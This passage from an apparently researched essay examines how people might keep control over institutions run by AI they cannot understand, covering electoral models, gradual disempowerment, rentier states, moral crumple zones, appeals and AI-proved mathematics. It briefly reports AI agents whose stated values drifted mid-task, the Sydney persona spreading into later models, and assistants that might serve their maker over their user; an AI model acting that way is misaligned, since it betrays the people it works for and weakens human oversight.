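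Across 3,002 decisions, people who had the AI's help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations. Judged against later in-depth evaluations by experts, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and people who also saw its reasons both did better than people working alone. Those who saw reasons followed the recommendation more often but did no better than those who saw only the recommendation. An earlier, 2024 version of the paper reported that reasons increased agreement by 12 points on criteria that called for personal judgment and made no clear difference on more objective ones. The pattern was similar for experts and non-experts.

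The reasons seem to have done more to persuade people than to help them find mistakes. This is a problem for the compromise, because an expert who follows a plausible explanation without checking it adds little protection. But these people were screening entries quickly and had nothing personal at stake. A rejected applicant has a strong motive to find the error, and she knows facts about her own life that the system may have missed.

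Canada's immigration department chose an understandable model from the start: a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests. The software sorts applications for temporary visas and automatically approves some applicants' eligibility. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared official documents about the system with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council praised the tree's transparency but suggested trying more complex models. The department kept the tree because it was easier to explain.

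Applicants seem to have gained little from this. On Reddit they compared bank balances, asked whether an American visa would speed things up, and used other people's experiences to estimate how long they would wait. One described a friend who had been refused a transit visa for insufficient finances after reporting 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours. The department's published assessment says the system is not difficult to explain, but gives little detail about which facts the system uses to sort applications.

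The study is weaker evidence about algorithms than it may seem. Officers make every refusal, and they do not see the software's rules or analysis, so publishing the whole decision tree would not have told the traveller why an officer turned him down. Also, only about 5% of the more than 3,200 posts collected were about temporary visas, and people with problems are probably more likely to post.

The posts bear on the objection that explanations help people cheat, because they suggest that secrecy can encourage some of the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. Das and colleagues point out that applicants who have to guess at the criteria may tailor their applications to the guess, or even misrepresent their circumstances, which gives officers more to check and may delay later applicants. The traveller knew he had been refused for not having enough money, but he did not know how much would have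 been enough.

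## What keeps institutions answerable to people in the long run

Unlike the traveller whom Canada refused a transit visa, Canadian citizens can vote out a government whose services get worse, and they do not need to understand the immigration department's software to do so. On the outcome view, this may be all the control people need. Voters can stay in charge of institutions they do not understand if they can see the results and dismiss whoever is responsible for bad ones.

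### Voting on results

In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, the political scientist John Ferejohn (1986) worked out how much control voters can get by judging politicians on results. He assumed that voters ignore campaign promises, because nothing makes a politician keep them, and consider only what he has done recently. They cannot see how hard he works, only a result that depends on both his effort and his luck. A minister may work hard in a recession and have little to show for it, or do nothing during a boom and look good. Voters therefore set a standard, keep him if the result meets it, and replace him if it does not.

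In the model, the result equals effort multiplied by luck. The politician finds out how lucky he is and then decides how hard to work. He does just enough to meet the standard, or nothing if meeting it would take more effort than re-election is worth to him.

Suppose re-election is worth 10 units of effort to him, and his luck is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If voters demand a result of 5, he needs 5 units of effort when his luck is 1 and 10 units when it is 0.5. If his luck is any worse, he gives up. Voters therefore get a result of 5 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 2.5. Other standards give them less:

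| Result voters demand | Luck he needs | Chance that he meets the standard | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 or more | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 or more | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0.8 or more | 20% | 1.6 |

A low standard lets him coast, and a high one makes him give up too often. If voters could see his luck as well as the result, they could demand 10 units of effort every time and get an average result of 5. Not knowing how much of the result was his doing costs them half of what they could have had. (The example keeps the value of re-election fixed. In the full model, it depends on the standards that voters will set later.)

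Ferejohn thought voters should hold politicians to the same standard forever, but Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, found a mistake in his calculation. Voters do better if they start out demanding and become more lenient, because a politician who expects an easier future works harder now to reach it. In an example with the same kind of luck, the politician's chance of re-election rises from 50% in the first term towards about 68%. Gieczewski and Li also discuss a related model in which the best arrangement for voters can end with a politician they never remove.

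That possibility matters for the outcome view because voters who care only about results might sensibly give up future control in exchange for more effort today. People who also value being able to change their government would find this a much worse deal.

### Seeing failures and blaming the right person

In Ferejohn's model, voters must be able to see the result, connect it to the politician and remove him. The outcome view depends on roughly the same conditions, and opaque technology makes the first two harder to meet.

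The same example, with invented percentages, shows how much this could matter. Suppose an automated service hides 40% of failures from voters. A minister who does nothing now keeps his job 40% of the time, so hard work gains him only 6 units instead of 10. The best standard voters can set falls to 3, and the average result to 1.5. If voters also excuse half of the failures they notice, because the minister blames the company that supplied the software, he loses his job for only 30% of failures, and the average result falls to 0.75.

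*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes Australia's Robodebt scheme as a failure of this kind. It argues that automation kept the cabinet from seeing the harm the scheme was doing, and that a manual bureaucracy would have collapsed under the complaints much sooner. The cabinet's ignorance is only part of the explanation, since officials knew about the legal problem. Deanna Amato's lawsuit did more to end the scheme than the elections of 2016 and May 2019. Australians returned the same coalition to power both times while the scheme was running, but they were voting on many other things, and most of them had never received a debt notice.

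Ferejohn's model suggests why voters may fail to protect a minority like the people who received those notices. Suppose three voters each demand 3 units for themselves. The politician needs only two votes, so he satisfies two voters and ignores the third. She lowers her demand to 2 to join the majority, and then one of the others has to undercut her. The bidding continues until nobody demands anything and the politician does no work. Ferejohn found that voters could regain control by agreeing to judge him on an overall measure, such as national income, instead of what each received.

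Voters need a measure of how well a system performs, and they have to believe it. For a system that decides claims, they would need published figures on how often it is wrong. Those figures would be useful even to people who had never made a claim.

The model also assumes that a politician who loses an election leaves office. In practice, a ruler who refused to leave might face strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who would not obey. These threats work because he needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

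### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these systems cannot run without people. The second reason is easy to miss because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI did most of the work better and more cheaply, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, even if no AI system tried to seize power and each one did what its owner asked.

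American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI replaced workers, that money would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale. A company that insisted on careful human oversight would probably lose business to one that did not. The expectation of automation could also speed it up, because firms and students would stop investing in skills that AI seemed likely to replace.

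In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep a harmful ideology going even after it ruined its followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote so much about Sydney that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could make other companies' models behave like it. The harm was small, and this is the most speculative part of the argument.

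States need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove that worry, and better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and share out the money would move the problem without solving it. People would then rely for their income on a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

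"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two possible outcomes. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer and safer and get better public services, but they have less and less influence over what happens.

Relative disempowerment is a serious problem for the outcome view. Voters who judge a government by its results have no reason to remove it while their lives are improving. They can punish most failures at the next election, but if elections no longer matter by the time results turn bad, they may have no way to respond.

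One response is to measure people's loss of influence so that voters can see it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of national income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how complicated new laws are. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that it would go so smoothly. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that such scenarios are full of feedback that makes matters worse and contain none that slows them down. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to replace people could cause major social conflict well before AI can replace them.

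Jedlička's criticism is fair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it might not work. But he shows only that more outcomes are possible than they allow for, not that resistance would succeed. Much would depend on when people reacted, since workers can threaten to stop work only while their employers still need them.

### The example of oil states

Some governments, known as "rentier states", get most of their money from oil or minerals rather than from their people's work. They gain much less from building schools than a government that relies on income tax, which collects more when educated people earn more. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future run on AI with these states. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose their reasons to invest in people. They think this "intelligence curse"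 would be worse than the curse of oil, because oil runs out and still takes some people to extract.

Oil states have a mixed record. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, then had a single autocrat for decades, and earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109 and most people there remained in abject poverty. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, therefore goes too far in claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

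Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt lead autocrats to build welfare states, as happened in Oman and most of the Gulf monarchies. So people whose work a ruler does not need can still have leverage if he fears them. Drago and Laine reply that the ruler can take back what he gave once the danger has passed. They also expect surveillance and armed drones to make revolt much less of a threat.

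Norway is a better reason for hope. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, yet it remains one of the richest and most democratic countries in the world. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and an active press when it found oil. Being democratic beforehand seems to have been important elsewhere too. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic avoided the harm.

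Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large income that does not depend on citizens' work, provided that people build the institutions first. The example does not show that they could survive if the state did not need citizens at all, because about 70% of the government's revenue still comes from other sources, and Norwegians still staff the hospitals, the army and the oil platforms.

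Drago and Laine would start to worry if rich countries came to depend on taxes from AI companies as heavily as some states depend on oil and minerals. In 2022, taxes on all companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia.

### Who could go on strike

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how social classes depend on each other. Feudal lords treated peasants harshly but needed them to grow food. Factory owners needed healthy workers who could read. European elites accepted welfare states and wider voting rights partly because they feared riots and strikes. In Carvalho's worst case, which he considers possible but not the most likely outcome, AI and robots would do the work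 and suppress the riots, leaving the rich with little material interest in how everyone else lived.

They might also become hard to tax. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. At present it pays tax on its profits, its workers' wages and the things it buys. If it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, there would be no wages or sales to tax.

Carvalho also points out that the power to strike could pass to the companies that supply AI. If a few of them provided most of a country's cognitive work, they could withhold it, much as a union withholds labour. If a government displeased them, its tax office might stop working. In Ferejohn's model, voters control politicians only through the politicians' desire to stay in office. That desire may weaken if companies hold the real power.

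This danger depends on AI having only a few suppliers. Carvalho thought it had become less likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable AI model that others could run themselves. If good AI is cheap everywhere, a country can change suppliers or develop its own. But workers would still lose their leverage, because cheap AI can replace them just as well.

Carvalho wants competition authorities to limit concentrated power, even where it does not raise prices. He also proposes that countries develop their own AI systems and choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose its councils. Legislators chosen by lot don't campaign, so a company cannot win influence over them by funding their campaigns. But choosing them this way would not help if whoever controlled the AI could ignore the legislature.

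### What a general strike would cost

A simple calculation illustrates how workers' leverage could shrink. Suppose a country's income is £100 billion a month, and the government takes 30% of it in tax. Every worker goes on strike for something that would cost the government £9 billion, while income from property and machines continues as before.

| | Labour supplies 60% of income | Labour supplies 10% of income |
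|---|---|---|
| Income lost each month | £60 billion | £10 billion |
| Tax lost each month | £18 billion | £3 billion |
| Tax the government still collects each month | £12 billion | £27 billion |
| Time until the strike has cost the government £9 billion | Half a month | Three months |

In the first case, the government loses more by holding out for over two weeks than by giving in. In the second, the strikers must go three months without wages to put the same pressure on the government, while it can easily pay its police.

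These figures are only an illustration, and they probably understate the difference, because today's machines mostly stop when the workers leave, while automated ones would keep running. Growth would not restore the strikers' leverage. If the economy became ten times as large, workers with 10% of its income would earn £100 billion a month between them, more than the £60 billion they earned before. They would be richer, but a strike would still cost the government only a tenth of its revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

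Labour's share of income is only a rough guide to its leverage, because some workers are much harder to do without than others. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, observes that nothing would happen if all the world's podcasters went on strike. Services make up about 80% of France's economy, but strikes in the remaining 20% can still paralyse the country. If labour's share fell to 10%, the remaining workers could have a great deal of leverage if they ran the power stations, but almost none if they were personal chefs.

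### Votes and property without economic need

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep their influence after the economy no longer depends on their labor. Poverty among older Americans fell from 30% to 13% between 1967 and 2000, and Carvalho cites research attributing the entire improvement to Social Security, the public pension scheme. Borretti calls retired people the most powerful group in every Western country. Their success is hard to reconcile with *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), which argues that democratic oversight does nothing to reverse the inequality created by private economic power.

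But pensioners have allies in workers, whom the economy does need. Workers pay for pensions partly because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI replaced nearly all workers, the owners of AI companies would be paying instead, and they would have no reason to expect to need the money themselves one day.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) formally models why votes might last anyway. In the model, an elite shares just enough of its wealth to make revolt not worth the risk. Revolts therefore never happen, but the threat of one determines how much the elite shares. People cannot trust a promise made only to get through a moment of danger, because the elite could break it once the danger passes. The elite can make the promise believable by giving people the vote and constitutional rights, which are hard to take back. Between 1820 and 1938, European countries tended to extend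 the vote when the threat of revolution was greater, which fits the model fairly well.

On this account, people accepted the vote because it would last even after they lost the power that had won it. That supports the reply that political rights can survive when people are no longer needed economically. But a nineteenth-century government that took the vote away would have risked renewed unrest. A government with automated police and few workers might not face that risk, and in the model it has no other reason to keep its promise.

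Property might also protect people. According to *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025), AI able to do most human work would be both labour and capital. Someone who owned shares in it would, in effect, own part of the workforce, and could live on the dividends after losing her job. This would help only if ownership were widespread. Shareholders would also depend on courts and police to protect their property, and Kulveit and colleagues note that states have seized property before. People who lived on dividends instead of wages would therefore still need some other source of leverage over the state.

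### Time to act and better information

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether people would lose their leverage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI affects society when people put it to use, not when a laboratory develops it. Between development and use, people make many decisions about what to buy, what to permit and how to organise the work, and each one is a chance to influence the outcome. Their argument does not require AI to improve slowly, and they think it would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves.

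"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, inequality and the concentration of power become more urgent problems than a sudden catastrophe. It disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about how free people are at each step of adopting AI. A hospital manager can decide not to buy a program, but if every competing hospital has used it to cut costs, she may not be able to refuse for long. Regulators can protect her by setting the same rules for all hospitals. Setting common rules is harder when the competitors are countries.

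oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the two researchers' original essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it is no evidence against the argument. An interviewer for Persuasion (2026) raised a better objection, telling Narayanan that a change on the scale of electricity would seem abnormal even if it took decades. Narayanan agreed that people should take the technology seriously. For long-run control, a slow change is useful if people spend the time building institutions, as Norway did before it found oil.

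AI could also make voters better at judging results. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall argues that most people don't have time to follow what their representatives do, which leaves politicians free to be lazy or to serve special interests. An AI assistant could monitor every council meeting, report decisions that affect its user, and track what the user's representative does between elections. Hall cites Snyder and Strömberg's research on American newspapers, which found that where the press covered politicians more closely, voters knew more about them and the politicians worked harder.

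In the example based on Ferejohn's model, hidden failures and misplaced blame had reduced the average result to 0.75. An assistant that exposed every failure and identified who was responsible would raise it back to 2.5, and one that also separated effort from luck could raise it to 5. Better monitoring could therefore improve results substantially without requiring voters to understand the systems their government used.

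Hall acknowledges several obstacles. In his experiments, AI agents' stated values shifted as they worked, and small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal could reverse an AI's advice on how to vote. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could access the party's website but very little from established newspapers. The hardest problem is ownership, because a citizen who asks her assistant to file a complaint against the company that built it cannot be sure whether it will act in her interest or the company's.

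Even a perfect assistant would only help people see failures and assign blame. Voters would still need a way to make officials act on what they learned. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes independent boards that can withdraw permission for a government AI system, and "sunset clauses" that automatically shut down an emergency system after a set time. Under a sunset clause, a system's supporters must organise to keep it, whereas normally the people it harms must organise to stop it. If Australia's parliament had put such a clause on Robodebt, ministers who wanted to renew it would have had to defend in public a method that tribunals had repeatedly rejected, though a government with a majority could still have renewed it.

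## Which roles people could keep

People might keep five roles in a world run by technology they cannot follow. They might decide what systems are for, oversee them, hear appeals against them, explain what the systems have found, or do things that others value because a person does them. A sunset clause supports the first role by giving legislators a regular occasion to decide whether an automated system still serves its purpose.

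| Role | What the person has to understand | When the influence is only nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | What people want and what they would give up for it | Nobody checks whether the system pursues the goal that people meant |
| Overseeing | How the system fails and how to take over from it | The overseer lacks the time, information or authority to step in |
| Hearing appeals | The facts of the case and the rule that applies | The person takes the system's output as proof, or cannot overturn it |
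| Explaining | The result itself, in depth | Nobody with power acts on the explanation |
| Doing things valued because a person does them | The activity, such as chess | The influence ends where the activity does |

### Setting goals

Citizens can set goals for a system without knowing how it works. Suppose a welfare office receives 100,000 valid claims a year and has to choose between two programs. One takes three weeks and wrongly refuses 1% of the claims. The other takes one week and wrongly refuses 3%. The faster program would get most people their money two weeks sooner, but it would wrongly refuse 2,000 more people a year. Anyone can weigh that choice, although Dong and colleagues found that claimants and other people may weigh such trade-offs differently.

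A goal is hard to turn into instructions. A minister who tells a department to recover overpaid benefits presumably means money that people owe. But the department can also meet a dollar target by billing people who owe nothing, as Australia's did under Robodebt. People who set a goal have real influence only if somebody compares the results with what they meant and they have enough power to get the instructions changed.

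Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that even if AI did nearly all mathematical research, people would still have to formulate questions and decide which matter most. They concede that AI may eventually do this better too.

A good mathematical question leads somewhere interesting, and an AI might well become better than people at finding such questions. That matters less in politics, because whether a country should prefer faster payments or fewer wrongful refusals depends on what its people want, which an AI could at best predict. If a government acted on the prediction without asking them, they might get the policy they would have chosen, but they would have no way to change their minds.

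### Overseeing, and taking the blame

An overseer watches a system and steps in when it goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) described how a person in this role can take the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

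One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but a clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

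Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up so steeply that the wings lost lift and the plane stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but at the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning began again, as if he had made things worse. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people aboard. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, where they did more monitoring than flying.

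Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, and that automation has made flying much safer overall. She objects that pilots kept the responsibility after losing much of the control. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however little of the flight the pilot controls.

The same thing happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The local police chief soon said Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators then found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the car's built-in automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

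Elish chose these accidents to illustrate her idea, so they cannot show how often overseers take the blame unfairly. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the public heard about the accidents only after investigators had traced the fault to the software.

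Overseeing a system takes more understanding than setting its goals. The pilots needed to recognise an unfamiliar failure within seconds, and to have recent practice at flying by hand, which a reliable autopilot gave them little chance to get. An official who has half a minute to approve each of a program's decisions is worse off, because she has almost no influence on decisions that are issued under her name.

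### Hearing appeals

A person who hears appeals usually has more time than a pilot and can consider evidence from outside the system. She does not have to know how a program works to find that it used the wrong income figure. But she needs access to the evidence and must be willing to believe that the program could be wrong.

The British Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, shows what happens otherwise. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Yorkshire, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 a judge accepted the computer's figures and ordered him to pay the money plus £321,000 in costs. Courts convicted hundreds of other branch managers of theft or false accounting. A group of 555 branch managers, most of whom had no convictions, later sued the Post Office and obtained records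 of known faults. In December 2019, the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls.

Having a human judge with full power to rule in his favour did not help Castleton. The judge would not have needed to understand programming if he had seen the fault records, or if the Post Office had been required to prove that its software was reliable.

European law has made it somewhat harder for institutions to pass off automated decisions as human ones. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's credit, makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender "draws strongly" on. A bank therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee confirm what the score implies.

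An office's budget often shows whether the right to appeal its decisions is real. Suppose an office makes a million decisions a year and 2% of the people concerned appeal. If each of the 20,000 appeals takes two hours, the office needs about 25 people working 1,600 hours a year. If it employs two, they have less than ten minutes for each appeal. On these figures, hearing appeals would probably give a few people an important job but would not employ many of those whom the software had replaced.

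### Explaining what AI has found

Researchers in mathematics and theoretical computer science quickly had to take on the role of explainers after October 26, 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether any choice of true or false for *n* variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*". There are 2ⁿ possible choices. The hypothesis held that, for some constant *c* greater than zero, every method needs about 2ᶜⁿ steps. In OpenAI's method, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows, so no such constant exists.

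Two days later, Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted their own proofs, which aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest possible method. He advised anyone who wanted to understand the result to start with O'Donnell's paper. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary proof of only 18 pages. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and to work out and write up the proof. So people were already sharing the work of explanation with AI.

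Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, doubts that the job will last. He told AFP that researchers used to do both the glamorous work of solving problems and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining the answers (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026). He now expects AI to do most of the solving and leave the rest to people, "until next year". He would have preferred a person to find the proof and describe the thinking behind it, because he considers that thinking often more valuable than the solution. Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, felt vindicated and thought the field was well worth entering.

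The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, is much harder to explain. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had proved it with the company's AI model, Claude. He published 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) points out that no human has read them. To know that the hypothesis is true, people need only trust Lean and check that the code states the hypothesis correctly.

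Almost all mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and they wanted a proof largely for the new ideas it would contain. Pagel writes that nobody knows where in the code those ideas are. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is about why something is true, which this proof does not explain. However, Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people soon cut the code to 300,000 lines, and in one version to 76,000, and that leading mathematicians were starting to understand the proof.

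In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, the economist Filipe Campante expects such explainers to be in demand. He and his colleagues ran an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in which they asked some readers to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers then trusted the news less, including the newspaper, but they visited its site more and were more likely to remain subscribers. Campante argues that trustworthy sources became more valuable to them because trust was scarcer, and that understanding will also become more valuable as it becomes scarcer.

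The comparison holds only as long as people explain better than AI does, and someone has to pay them to do it. A panel advising on AI and mathematics has recommended funding experts to analyse AI's results, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. If AI companies paid, the explainers would depend on the firms whose work they were examining. They would also have little influence over what those firms studied or published, which worried Paturi.

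New explainers also need training. A mathematician with 45 years' experience writes in Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* that AI can now solve many of the problems supervisors used to give doctoral students. Etingof and Gerovitch would judge young mathematicians less by their papers and more by talks, discussion and oral examinations.

None of this makes up for everything researchers feel they have lost. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who does not expect to prove another theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it". Two days after OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of mathematics' most famous problems, a speaker at Berkeley told about 150 students and researchers that their profession might not exist when they graduated, and they responded angrily. These people understand mathematics far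 better than almost anyone else, so their distress is further evidence that people can feel unneeded even when they understand the subject.

In a statement quoted in *End of Civilization News*, Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, says that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding and that he thinks about his own ideas without AI. On that view, even if a machine proves a theorem first, mathematicians still have the job of understanding it.

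### Chess after the machines won

Chess players have lived with superior machines for much longer. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Harari wrote in his 2018 *Atlantic* article that people and computers played well as teams for several years afterwards. But computers had since become so good, he wrote, that their human partners had lost their value and might soon be irrelevant. This suggests that jobs working alongside AI may not last.

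He was right about the teams, because a human partner has almost nothing to contribute to a chess program as strong as Stockfish. Stockfish has a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's highest, according to Skye Jacobs in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*. Under the usual rating formula, a player 800 points weaker than his opponent can expect to score about one point in a hundred games. This is only a rough guide, because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents.

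Yet far more people play chess than before. *Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026) reports that Chess.com had 35 million accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million members, who played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026. Many of those accounts may be inactive. The official world rating list is firmer evidence, and it grew from about 352,000 players at the end of 2019 to more than 500,000 in 2025, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Präsident des Weltschachverbands*. The pandemic and a television series, *The Queen's Gambit*, set off the boom, so the strength of the machines neither caused nor prevented it.

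Chess audiences have grown too. The organisers of the 2025 Norway Chess tournament say its streams had 24 million views, according to Veja's *O milenar jogo de xadrez descobre novas formas de atrair público* (2026).

Computers have changed how the best players play. Grandmasters memorise long sequences of moves that they have checked with programs, and all 12 slow games in the 2018 world championship were draws. Carlsen has since promoted a form of chess with random starting positions, which makes memorised openings nearly useless. Younger players use the programs to find slightly weaker moves that a human opponent will not have prepared for.

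It is doubtful that much other work could survive this way. Alberto, in *Audience at a Magic Show*, objects that people enjoy watching Carlsen play chess but would be happy to get their mathematics from a machine. Chess fans want to see two people compete, and a better move from a computer would spoil that, whereas someone who needs a tax return or a bridge wants the product. Live music and sport are like chess, while nursing and teaching fall in between, since patients and pupils want both a good result and a person's attention.

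A chess player needs to understand chess but not the chess program Stockfish, and she chooses every move herself. Opponents, clubs and audiences need her. But this gives her no influence over a bank or a welfare office, and only a few players can make a living from chess.

### Two philosophers on life without being needed

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that people should welcome the end of work, because most jobs are bad for the people who do them and are getting worse. But he worries about what automation does to the rest of life. He argues that it cuts the link between people's efforts and the results that matter, as when a machine finds the cure a scientist was looking for. He also worries that machines will be hard to understand and that people will become passive recipients of what machines do for them.

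Danaher proposes a life built largely around games, in the broad sense used by the philosopher Bernard Suits. A golfer, for example, could walk to the hole and drop the ball in, but she accepts a rule that makes the task harder so that she can play. A machine that plays better does not make her effort pointless, because getting the ball into the hole has little value in itself. In such a life, people could still develop skills, make friends and achieve difficult things.

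The main objection is that achievements in games matter too little. A doctor who cures a patient has helped someone else, whereas a golfer's best round changes almost nothing outside the game. Danaher accepts that this is a loss, but he thinks machines will take over many important achievements anyway, and that people can value doing something well for its own sake.

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do practically anything and society is reasonably well governed. People would lose their jobs and also many of their practical reasons for leisure activities. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy, as opposed to shallow redundancy, which affects only work. Today even a rich person has to exercise to become fit, but a perfect medicine could make exercise unnecessary. Parents might find that a robot would bring up their child better than they could.

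He nevertheless thinks that such a life could be extremely good. People could have intense pleasure and rich experiences, do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals. They might also still have some purposes they didn't have to invent, for instance if a tradition or a friend required a particular person to do something herself. If people found such a life boring, technology could change them so that they didn't get bored.

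Danaher also considers merging people with machines. He grants that this could preserve their agency, but he prefers games. Merging might only equip people to keep competing for work, and it could make them more dependent on technology. Much of the technology needed for merging is also a long way off.

The most important objection to Bostrom's account is that he assumes the problem of control has been solved. He does this deliberately, to isolate the question of what would be worth doing if everything else went well. But people whom technology had made content probably wouldn't notice if their world stopped being well governed, or object if they did. Danaher's players are also vulnerable, since somebody else would own the machines that fed them. Both books describe how people might live well without being needed, but those people would have little leverage over whoever provided for them.

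### What experts have expected

In the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts whether, by 2035, the designers of AI-powered systems would allow people to "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. Of the 540 technology developers, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists who answered, 56% said no and 44% said yes (Anderson and Rainie, *The Future of Human Agency*, 2023).

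The organisers chose whom to invite instead of drawing a random sample, so the split describes only the people who replied. The question was also about design, so someone could expect companies to build systems that are hard to control and still think courts or regulators would give people a say.

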